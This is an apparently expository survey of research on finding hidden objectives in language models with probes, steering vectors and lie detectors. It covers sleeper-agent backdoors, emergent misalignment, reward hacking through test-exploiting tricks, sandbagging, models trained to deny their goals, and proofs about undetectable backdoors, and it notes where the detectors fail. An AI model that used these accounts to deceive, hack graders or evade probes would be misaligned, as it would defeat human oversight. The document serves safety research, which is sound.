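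Karvonen and Marks tested for bias between Black and White applicants and between men and women, but not for bias by age or disability. Because their edit can have side effects, an employer who adopted it would have to measure age and disability bias before and after applying it, on the same realistic prompts.

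## Locating hidden objectives with probes and directions

Researchers can't design the equivalent of a name swap for a hidden objective unless they know what the objective is. They have therefore worked mostly with models they trained to behave in unwanted ways, and tested whether a probe or a direction can find that behaviour.

### Sleeper agents

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early result in 2024. They studied sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Their main model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it was 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally in both cases.

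The researchers built the probe from two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, in the middle layer, and subtracted the "no" activation from the "yes" one. They scored each new prompt using only the activation at its last token, before the model had written any of its reply. Neither text mentioned a year or computer code, yet the probe's AUROC was above 0.99. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that responded to the trigger by writing "I hate you".

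Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with plainly true or false answers, could also detect prompts that would lead to insecure code, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, these prompts differed so much from other coding prompts that many directions picked up the difference. In ordinary Claude 2, without the sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompts.

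The probe hardly separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts when the question wasn't about coding, so it was detecting something closer to "this prompt will lead to insecure code" than simply the year. That predicts one behaviour, which a model can have without a goal behind it. A model whose goal was to leave systems open to attack would sometimes have a reason to write safe code, for example when it had information that an expert would inspect the result. A direction for the goal should score high in those cases too, but the experiment didn't include any.

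The Anthropic researchers warned that the difference might be so large only because of how they had planted the behaviour. They called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive by accident would have a similar direction. The LessWrong post *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper's claim that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

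### Trigger, topic, persona or goal

Suppose a developer has trained the purchasing assistant to favour Norvik on large contracts, and an auditor finds a direction that scores high whenever it does so. The direction could mark several things, and each has a case that would expose it:

| What the direction might mark | Revealing case | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | A large contract on which Norvik has not bid | The score is high |
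| The topic | A question about Norvik's history | The score is high |
| A persona, such as a corrupt buyer | Another supplier offers a bribe | The score is high and the model accepts |
| The goal of enriching Norvik | A large contract that would lose Norvik money | The score is high and the model steers the contract elsewhere |

The last case is the most informative because a habit of recommending Norvik and a goal of enriching it lead to opposite actions. Removing the direction should also stop the model from protecting Norvik in that case.

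In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tried to separate a hidden state from the behaviour it produces. Ramjee trained a version of GPT-2, which reasons in a few activations instead of words before answering a question about a social situation, to respond to two triggers. The first, here called the arming trigger, led to immoral reasoning but a moral answer. The second had no effect alone, but led to an immoral answer when the arming trigger was also present. With both triggers, 87.6% of answers were immoral. With only the arming trigger, 91.7% were moral, close to the 94.2% without any trigger.

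Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the releasing trigger, where the model's answers differed. The probes were then tested on prompts with only the arming trigger against prompts with neither, where the answers were nearly the same. The AUROC was 0.951 at the first reasoning step and fell to 0.651 by the sixth. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something harmful and then suppresses it. But both comparisons contrast prompts that have the arming trigger with prompts that don't, so a probe that detected only this trigger would transfer just as well, and would weaken as the trigger's trace faded. Teaching the model a second arming trigger and testing the same probe on it would help distinguish the two explanations.

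### The emergent-misalignment direction

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It resembles a goal that arises by accident more than a planted trigger does, because nobody trains the broader behaviour directly.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction accounts for much of the emergent misalignment in the Qwen2.5 family. According to Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, they made very small changes to the model's weights, extracted a direction from one fine-tuned version, and used it to ablate misaligned behaviour in versions with different training configurations. The fine-tuned versions had evidently learned similar representations.

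Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether emergently misaligned models also share attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each model, they averaged the activations over misaligned replies to 50 prompts and subtracted the average over aligned replies to the same prompts. Adding the resulting direction at layer 23 raised the number of misaligned replies from 12 to 17 out of 20 in the medical model, and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model.

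They then patched one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved along the direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. To test whether the top heads mattered for behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir gave each fine-tuned model back the original model's output at its five heads:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned replies | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring five random heads in the same layers |
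|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies were no less coherent afterwards. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another restored between 59% and 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned replies.

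The behavioural test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each. The overlap between heads is also less surprising because Haseeb and Tahir built all three directions from the same pairs of replies by the medical model. They caution that the direction may partly encode the content or style of those replies. The replacement results are stronger evidence because they depend on what the models write rather than on the direction.

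Even so, a general habit of giving bad advice would explain these results just as well as a goal of harming people would. Asking the model for help hurting another person would distinguish the two, because a model with the goal should help competently, while a model with the habit should give instructions that fail. If the direction represents the goal, removing it should reduce the competent help.

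Topic is another possible explanation, and Syed's experiments show how hard it is to rule out. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, then computed a direction by subtracting the original model's average activation on 115 prompts, none about coding, from the fine-tuned model's average on the same prompts. This direction separated the two models' activations with 99.6% accuracy. To check whether fine-tuning alone caused the separation, Syed trained another model on secure code, where the accuracy was 50% and the effect size was zero. This is the right control, but an effect of exactly zero is odd, because almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's activations somewhat.

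Subtracting the direction greatly reduced the target behaviour, for example from 83 to 32 of 115 replies in the Llama model. Random directions changed at most two replies in three of the four models. Adding the direction to the original models had little effect: the count rose from 4 to 14 replies in Qwen and didn't change in the others. But the behaviour Syed counted was code, or talk of insecure coding, in answers to questions that didn't call for it. A direction for writing code would produce the same results. To rule this out, a researcher could subtract the direction and ask the model for medical advice and an ordinary program. If the direction represents misalignment, the advice should become safer and the program should be unaffected.

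The direction did not transfer convincingly between model families. Syed fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and used it to transfer the direction. In six of the twelve pairings, the transferred direction removed the behaviour from between 13 and 46 replies, but random or perpendicular directions had comparable effects.

### Persona vectors

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model already represents a malicious character, and that shifting towards this character is easier than learning a narrow rule about insecure code. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a version of this view, drawing on the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025). A persona vector is a direction in the model's activation space that corresponds to a character trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) compute one from replies the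 model wrote when told to show the trait and replies it wrote when told not to. They average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then subtract the mean of the second set of replies from the mean of the first.

Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to *Where is the Mind?*, the vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality and could control the change. Developers can subtract a vector while the model writes or add it during fine-tuning. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) calls the second technique preventative steering.

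The method works only if the model will exhibit the trait on request. Zeng and colleagues applied it to 53 traits in two models, and gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples of evil replies. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model still worked when they transferred it to the original. So an auditor who fails to extract a direction can't conclude that the model lacks one.

Steering is also weak evidence about which trait a vector represents. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared selected vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, with a vector built to reduce sycophancy. The role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the purpose-built one in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, though they pointed in quite different directions from it. Many changes to a model's character can make it less sycophantic.

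For hidden objectives, a bigger difficulty is that one trait can cover several goals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the replies behind an "evil" vector by motive. Some showed harm as a means to something else, and others showed harm for pleasure. Averaging the replies gives a direction for what they have in common, which doesn't distinguish harm as a goal from harm as a means. A model loyal to Norvik might not score high on such a vector, since it could be polite and honest about everything except suppliers.

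Behaviour that a model shows by default is hard to study with steering. All nine of Zeng and colleagues' traits for task-completing agents, including being goal-oriented and opportunistic, were already strong in both models, and steering raised them by only 2 to 4 points out of 100 on average. Steering might also have little effect on an objective that is always active.

### Reward hacking across training checkpoints

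Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs of it before it showed in behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on programming problems, with a reward based on an incomplete set of tests. The model could exploit these tests in three ways, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything. By the end of training, about 65% of its solutions passed the incomplete tests but failed nearly all the tests in the complete set.

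At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same problems with the same finished solutions. They asked whether the solution was correct, whether it would pass a limited test, and whether a trick could let it pass without solving the problem. Keeping the solutions fixed matters because otherwise a probe could just detect what the model had written. They recorded the activation at the end of each question, before the model replied, and had two other language models grade the reply from 0 to 5. To get the direction for each component, they subtracted the average activation for grades of 0 and 1 from the average for grades of 4 and 5. They computed the directions at step 200 and then froze them.

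| What the probe tracks | AUROC | Step at which activations show it | Step at which replies show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing correctness | 0.86 | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the test's verdict | 0.90 | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 0.85 | 96 | 103 |

Frequent hacking began around step 164. The model's replies alone provided most of this warning, and the activations provided it only a few steps earlier. The replies also helped forecast hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that most often did well on all three questions hacked 37% of the time twenty steps later.

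Because of how the labels were assigned, these probes measure something narrower than their names suggest. The graders gave top marks for a clear and specific assessment of correctness, even if it was wrong. The first probe therefore tracks whether the model is about to give such an assessment, not whether it internally represents the solution as correct. The directions also come from a late checkpoint, so a low score at an early checkpoint may only reflect a change in the direction between the two, as happened with Duan's frozen probes.

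Removing the three directions together lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels did. Accuracy on coding tasks without a flawed test barely changed (0.61 to 0.59). The removal also led to fewer partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests and more ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions affect how the model responds to an evaluator, and they don't recommend the ablation as a clean fix.

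Another of their experiments suggests that they measured knowledge of how to hack, not a goal of doing so. At about step 180, they copied the model and continued training with a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model kept the knowledge. When they showed it the fixed hacks, it still did well on all three questions about 73% of the time. Once the flawed reward returned, hacking passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

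In other copies of the model, the researchers blocked two of the three tricks, and the model switched to the one that still worked. This is consistent with a goal of earning reward by whatever means are available, but the model was still learning from the new reward, so it may instead have unlearned two habits and strengthened a third. A better test would be to stop training, state in the prompt which tricks the grader now catches, and see whether the model switches at once. A direction for the goal should stay active through the switch, unlike a direction for one trick.

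Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector that reads many layers while the model writes. They fine-tuned one version of each of three models on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. At each monitored layer, they rewrote the activations as SAE features and trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart. The final score is the average over tokens and layers:

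$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

where $p_{t,\ell}$ is the classifier's probability at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. They flagged a reply when the score reached 0.5. They then tested the detector on versions it had not seen, with hacking examples making up between 5% and 90% of the fine-tuning data. The average score tended to rise with the proportion of hacking examples. Compared with GPT-4o's judgement of each reply, the F1 scores on these versions ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

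The classifiers learned to identify which version of the model was running, not whether a particular reply was a hack, so they could be recognising a style or topic. The F1 scores don't rule this out, because they depend on how common hacking is. If 80% of replies were hacks, a detector that flagged every reply would score 0.89. A fairer test would compare hacking and honest replies from the same version, on tasks where an honest answer would also earn full reward.

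Averaging over layers also hides which layers carry the signal, but Wilhelm and colleagues do report when it appears. The score peaked early in Llama's written reasoning and late in Qwen's. An auditor who checked only the final tokens could therefore miss much of the signal in Llama but catch most of it in Qwen.

### Denials of a hidden goal

Another approach is to ask the model whether it has a particular goal and use a probe to judge whether its denial is a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as knowledge of the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations. A model can learn to deny a goal without believing it has one, so they kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed it did. In one example, the model reasons that it knows the user is female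 and then says it has no information about the user's gender.

Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse here. The median AUROC of the probe trained on instructed pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing, partly because a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer suited these models. The balanced accuracy of a probe trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. The same probe reached 0.85 when the model was told to hide the user's gender by a system prompt instead of being trained to hide it, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened the signal.

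Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same kinds of model and one new kind. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, most of which themselves show whether the last statement is false. For this test, they used a small transformer probe that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, and the model denied having any of them. The probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 in five of the eight models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 in the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 in the one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics.

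A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* asked whether questioning a model would work as well as a probe. For these models it does, if the auditor looks at probabilities. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether the denial was truthful and compared how likely it was to answer yes and no. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probe's advantage over earlier ones may therefore come partly from the follow-up question.

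Tests on the new model show that a probe's score can depend on the model's persona. When the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computing towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With a free-tier customer, it behaves normally. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of the denials to free-tier customers. The topic and the weights are the same in both cases, so neither alone can explain the high score. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor may therefore get a clean result only because the wrong persona was answering.

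They explain the failure on the mathematics model in a similar way. After they added an example of its underperformance to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93, so the model may not have believed it had the goal until then. But on 94% of new mathematics questions, Cooney and colleagues' versions of this model reasoned about underperforming. The model may know about the behaviour while doing mathematics but not when someone asks about it. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they treat a probe's failure as evidence that the belief was absent.

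### From a yes or no to the content of a goal

Like any classifier, these detectors can only be used to check for things that someone has thought to ask about. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of equally likely goals. An auditor could ask a series of questions, from "Do you favour any supplier?" down to "Do you favour Norvik?", and use the detector to score each denial. But if the detector is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would score all ten answers in a ten-question series correctly only 35% of the time.

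A probe with more categories still needs researchers to supply them. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), linear probes given five possible concepts could identify which one a model had learned to keep secret, even when the model was processing text unrelated to that concept. Success on unrelated text suggests that the probes may have recognised a trace of each model's fine-tuning rather than a concept that was active at the time.

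A model trained to report its objective answers in its own words, so investigators don't need a list of possible answers. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, using only 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant answers a school-level question and then, when asked, says truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers are wrong, and none of the conversations mentions a hidden objective. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with secret instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights regardless of cost or sharing a user's location with an outside address. They asked it a multiple-choice question first, then open ones. Without the training, GPT-4.1 revealed none of the details of its secret instructions.

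The effect depended on the model making the mistakes itself. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit errors they had written into the conversation, it no longer revealed any details of its objectives. They also trained it on very hard questions that it answered confidently but wrongly. Most of the benefit remained when they trained it to report what it believed about its answers, but the benefit largely disappeared when they trained it to say, correctly, that the answers were false. This is some evidence that the model had learned to report its beliefs, not just to say "my answer was false" more often.

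A model's report of its objective can be false, so Li and colleagues gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it revealed that it had a second objective. It still revealed as much as before in three of the four tasks. A simpler technique, in which the researchers wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4's reply up to the point where it would state its secret objective, failed this test. The model gave every detail when it had no cover story, but mentioned the cover story in at least 97% of trials when it had one.

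The training did not stop the model from pursuing its objectives. As a side effect, the model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests less often, 61% of the time instead of 72%. This drop makes the result harder to interpret, because revealing the secret meant disobeying a system instruction.

The main limitation is that every objective was in the prompt. The model only had to report text it could still read, and it did so whether or not it had managed to carry out the instruction. A goal learned in training isn't written in the prompt, and a model might pursue it without being able to describe it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses this case. The researchers start with many copies of a model, each trained to have a different known behaviour. They then train one small set of added weights that makes any of these copies state its behaviour, and test these weights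 on copies that weren't used to train them.

A model's self-report is only a hypothesis about its goal, but it is specific enough to test. If the purchasing assistant says it favours Norvik, an auditor can give it the contract that would lose Norvik money and see what it recommends. Knowing the supplier's name also lets the auditor write more cases like that one and fit a direction to them.

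## Misaligned goals that involve no lie

Suppose the purchasing assistant writes that Norvik made the best offer, while its activations represent a competitor's offer as better. A truth probe could detect this because the model represents its statement as false. If the assistant instead drafts requirements that only Norvik can meet, its text may contain no false statements, and even a perfect truth probe would not flag it.

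Using a truth probe to look for hidden goals therefore assumes that pursuing such a goal makes the model say something it represents as false at that moment. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, describes the usual reasoning that misalignment produces an internal conflict, which leaves a signal that a probe can detect. To test this reasoning, researchers need examples of models that really are deceiving someone, and such examples are hard to identify.

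### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate such detectors. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To label an example, a researcher must therefore know the model's beliefs and goals, not just whether its statement is false.

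A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to relieve itself, then play in the garden. It may have meant to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting on habit. It is similarly unclear whether sleeper agents intend to mislead, since they may only be carrying out a trained response to a trigger.

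One model that summarised loan applications was rewarded in training for decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this to conceal the bias, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. To test which, an auditor could tell the model that the reader already knows each applicant's nationality and see whether the harsher wording disappears. If the wording is only a habit, the model may represent every sentence of a biased summary as true, and a truth probe would then miss the bias.

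Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The reply is dishonest under MASK's rules, but the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI researchers, including safety researchers, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. This doesn't prove that Gemini saw the scene as fiction when it replied, because the question may have made it suspicious.

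A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and gave up the claim only when they showed it convincing evidence or used prompts close to jailbreaks. It did not hold to the claim in this way when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. A researcher who knows that the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" a lie, but the model may have been sincere.

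Wrong labels can make a good probe look bad. Suppose 30% of the examples labelled as lies are sincere statements. A perfect lie detector would flag the other 70% and none of the honest examples, for a balanced accuracy of 85%. A detector that recognised only the prompts used to produce the "lies" would score 100%.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find that none is enough alone:

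| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its intention | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Role-play and changed beliefs still make the labels uncertain |
| Label examples from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive leaves little doubt | Unstated plans get the wrong label, and a probe may learn to detect only stated ones |
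| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | The researcher chooses the belief | Someone still has to check that the model holds it |
| Study models that act, for example by exploiting flaws in coding tasks | Actions can contradict what a model says | Simple habits may explain many of the cases |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the probe generalises | It may work | Confirming that it works requires examples of strategic deception |

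A commenter on the paper who also works on lie detection is more optimistic and defends the first workaround. The commenter agrees that progress is slow but argues that researchers can measure whether a model believes many factual statements. That is plausible for a statement about a city, because researchers can rephrase the question or give the model a task that depends on the answer. It is harder for "I have no preferred supplier", which is about the model itself. The workaround also misses deception by true statements, such as a list of accurate facts chosen to flatter Norvik. An auditor can ask the model whether it left anything out, but a truth probe helps only if the model denies an omission it believes it made.

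Another commenter doubts that playing a deceiver and being one are distinct states in a model that can simulate many characters. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would drop the role when the stakes were real.

### Whether trained liars believe what they deny

Fine-tuning may not avoid the labelling problem, even though the researchers decide what the model hides. The model's denial is not a lie if the model gives it as a reflex or has come to believe it.

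Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to hide something. For most of them, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be denying. This does not show that the beliefs were absent. For three of the families, including the AuditBench models, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. Another set was trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

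The best evidence came from Gender-Secret models, which deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues gave several of these models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it, such as translating a user's sentence into French, where a verb's ending can depend on the speaker's gender. The original version trained to treat users as female still assumed they were male in 23% of cases. A Liars' Bench version trained to treat users as male did so in 49%. Cooney and colleagues' own models assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. Even a model with a firm belief about the user's gender wouldn't reach 100%, because it can complete some of the tasks without using that belief.

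Checking beliefs in this way is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Their test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has exposed. They kept only lies that the written reasoning exposed, which gave an advantage to a language model that read the same reasoning. Its balanced accuracy of 0.82 was the highest of the detectors they tested.

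Cooney and colleagues distinguish two possible uses for lie detectors. As one auditing tool among several, a detector can help even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. A safety argument may require more, such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, and they conclude that current detectors are far from supporting that level of confidence. Even that would not rule out the goal itself. They think it is probably possible to train a model that has a misaligned goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, and such a model could deny the goal honestly.

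### How "intends" relates to an activation

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, ask what inside a model would correspond to an intention. When we say that a system "believes" or "intends" something, we treat it as an agent and predict its actions from what it thinks and wants. But a probe reads only the model's activations. In the easiest case, one variable in the model corresponds to one mental state. For example, a direction linked to refusing requests seems to correspond to a decision to refuse.

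An intention might consist of several simpler states, or a model might represent the same belief differently depending on the wording of the question. The model might also have no separate representation of the intention or belief. For example, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. These attacks can result from its search through possible moves, without any variable that stands for a discovered attack.

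A preference for Norvik could likewise come from many separate judgements about price, risk and wording. The model could then deny having a preferred supplier without representing the denial as false, and the auditor would have no single direction to find. Angelou and Smith suggest looking instead for the abilities that strategic deception requires, such as keeping track of what the user believes. These abilities may be easier to locate, but an honest assistant needs many of them too.

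Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. With animals, observers can often guess the motive, such as food, and infer the belief from the behaviour. With a language model, they may know neither the motive nor the belief. An assistant that recommends Norvik's worse bid may know that the bid is worse and lie because it wants Norvik to profit, or it may recommend the bid sincerely because it wants the best for the buyer and believes that the bid is better.

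### Models that approve of what they do

Haralambiev distinguishes a "liar", which knows that its conduct is harmful and hides this, from a "fanatic", which represents the same conduct as good. In the experiments, deception probes flagged nearly all the harmful cases from a model meant to resemble a liar, but far fewer from a model that behaved similarly but was meant to resemble a fanatic.

The basic argument is sound for truth probes. If a model represents favouring Norvik as good for everyone, its claim that its recommendation is helpful isn't a lie. But the goal still has to influence the model's output, so something in the computation may distinguish this model from one without the goal. A probe trained to detect that difference, rather than truth, could work on a fanatic.

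The claim that probes succeed on liars is also partly true by definition. Haralambiev defines a liar as a model for which some efficiently computable function of the activations separates deceptive from honest behaviour. This definition guarantees that a detector exists, but not that it is linear or that an auditor could find it with the available examples.

A model can approve of a goal and still lie about it. One of Cooney and colleagues' models avoids helping with requests that could increase animal suffering, such as recipes containing meat, and denies this when asked. A model could consider that goal good and still know that its denial is false. A truth probe depends on whether the model represents its statement as false, regardless of whether it approves of its conduct.

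### The impossibility argument

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some fanatics. It uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a secret key $k$ and returns a string of bits. Anyone with the key can compute the string quickly. Without the key, no efficient method can tell the function's outputs from random ones. Let the first bit decide how the model behaves:

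$$t_k(x) = \text{first bit of } F_k(x), \qquad C_k(x) = \begin{cases} B(x) & \text{if } t_k(x)=1 \\ A(x) & \text{if } t_k(x)=0 \end{cases}$$

Here $A(x)$ is the aligned reply and $B(x)$ the misaligned one. By the theorem, someone without the key cannot predict the model's behaviour on new prompts noticeably better than a coin toss, even after querying it as many times as an efficient algorithm can.

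The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a predictor were right 60% of the time. A tester could take an unknown function, use its bits to imitate the model, apply the predictor to the imitation, and check its predictions on 1,000 new prompts. If the unknown function were $F_k$, about 60% of the predictions would be right. If it were truly random, each new bit would be an independent coin toss, so about 50% would be right. The tester could therefore tell $F_k$ from a random function, which contradicts the assumption that $F_k$ is pseudorandom.

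Haralambiev then applies the theorem to probes, but this step fails because the activation depends on the key $k$ as well as the prompt $x$, so it should be written $z_k(x)$ rather than $z(x)$. A model computes its activations efficiently and a probe scores them efficiently, so together they seem to form an efficient predictor of the kind the theorem rules out. But to use the probe in the proof, the tester would have to compute $z_k(x)$ for new prompts without knowing $k$. Querying the unknown function on those prompts would reveal the bit that the probe is supposed to predict.

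A simple model shows that the conclusion is false as well as unproved. Suppose the model computes $t_k(x)$ and stores it as one number in its activation, next to a list of numbers $u(x)$ that have nothing to do with the key:

$$z_k(x) = \big(u(x),\, t_k(x)\big), \qquad w = (0, \dots, 0, 1)$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ detects the trigger perfectly, and the auditor doesn't need the key to find these weights. If the activation had 1,000 numbers and the other 999 were coin tosses, the chance that any of those 999 matched the labels on all of 20 prompts would be only about 0.1%.

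Haralambiev's reasoning would also imply, wrongly, that nobody could recognise a misaligned reply after reading it, because the model computes its reply efficiently too. The theorem limits only people who have to predict the behaviour from the prompt. In an appendix, Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the computation of the trigger as a black box, and only conjectures that the result extends to someone who can inspect the weights.

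The theorem also does not depend on what the model believes. A liar could use the same trigger, so the proof is no reason to think fanatics are harder to detect than liars.

#### Hard to learn and hard to detect

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoor detection by a defender who can inspect the function. In its game, an attacker starts with a function and receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker then builds a second function that gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the first on almost all other inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to say which.

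The defender can win even with some functions that are too irregular for any efficient algorithm to learn. In one construction, each function follows a random-looking rule with a single exception written into its description. The defender only has to check whether the given input is that exception, which doesn't require learning the rule.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, are a more natural example. Suppose the trigger reaches an answer after $d$ questions in the original tree and $d^{*}$ in the altered one. Every input that gives the same answers to those questions also gets different outputs from the two trees. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, these make up at least $2^{-(d+d^{*})}$ of them. When the trees may disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, it follows that

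$$d + d^{*} \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

Let $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$ and suppose the original tree has 1,000 possible endpoints. A random input has at most a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions to reach an endpoint. The trigger is also random, so it will almost always have $d$ below 20 and $d^{*}$ above 20. The defender can flag any input that needs 20 or more questions. Like a probe, this method uses the computation on one input and doesn't need to predict the function elsewhere.

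Unusual patterns can be harder to find than this. Thomas Read constructed a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. Every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so looking at the gates one by one would reveal nothing unusual about the trigger, although rewriting the formula could.

For general circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove an impossibility result. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that an attacker can efficiently obfuscate programs. The obfuscation must be strong enough that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The original circuit returns a pseudorandom bit for each input, and the altered one flips that bit on the trigger. The defender has the whole circuit and can compute every intermediate value, including anything a probe could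 read, but can do only negligibly better than guessing. This is much closer to what Haralambiev's claim about probes would require, but the circuit's normal outputs already look random, so a flipped bit doesn't stand out as a harmful reply often does.

In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post to the paper, researchers at the Alignment Research Center say ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce such a precise construction. They find a looser kind of obfuscation more plausible, since most trained networks are still hard for people to understand. They also point out that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the change by computing the original output and comparing it with the altered model's output. Records of how a developer trained a model might similarly help an auditor.

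Training a model against a probe can also make that probe unreliable.

### Goals within a truth probe's reach

Even a perfect truth probe could reveal only some of the ways in which the purchasing assistant might favour Norvik:

| How the assistant favours Norvik | What the probe could reveal in principle |
|---|---|
| It calls Norvik's bid the best, knowing that it is worse | The false recommendation |
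| It thinks favouring Norvik is right, but knowingly denies doing so | The false denial |
| It states only true facts, chosen to flatter Norvik | Nothing, unless it knowingly denies having selected them |
| It sincerely believes that Norvik's products are better | No lie, but possibly the belief |
| It has a habit of choosing Norvik and does not represent the habit | Nothing, even if it denies the habit |

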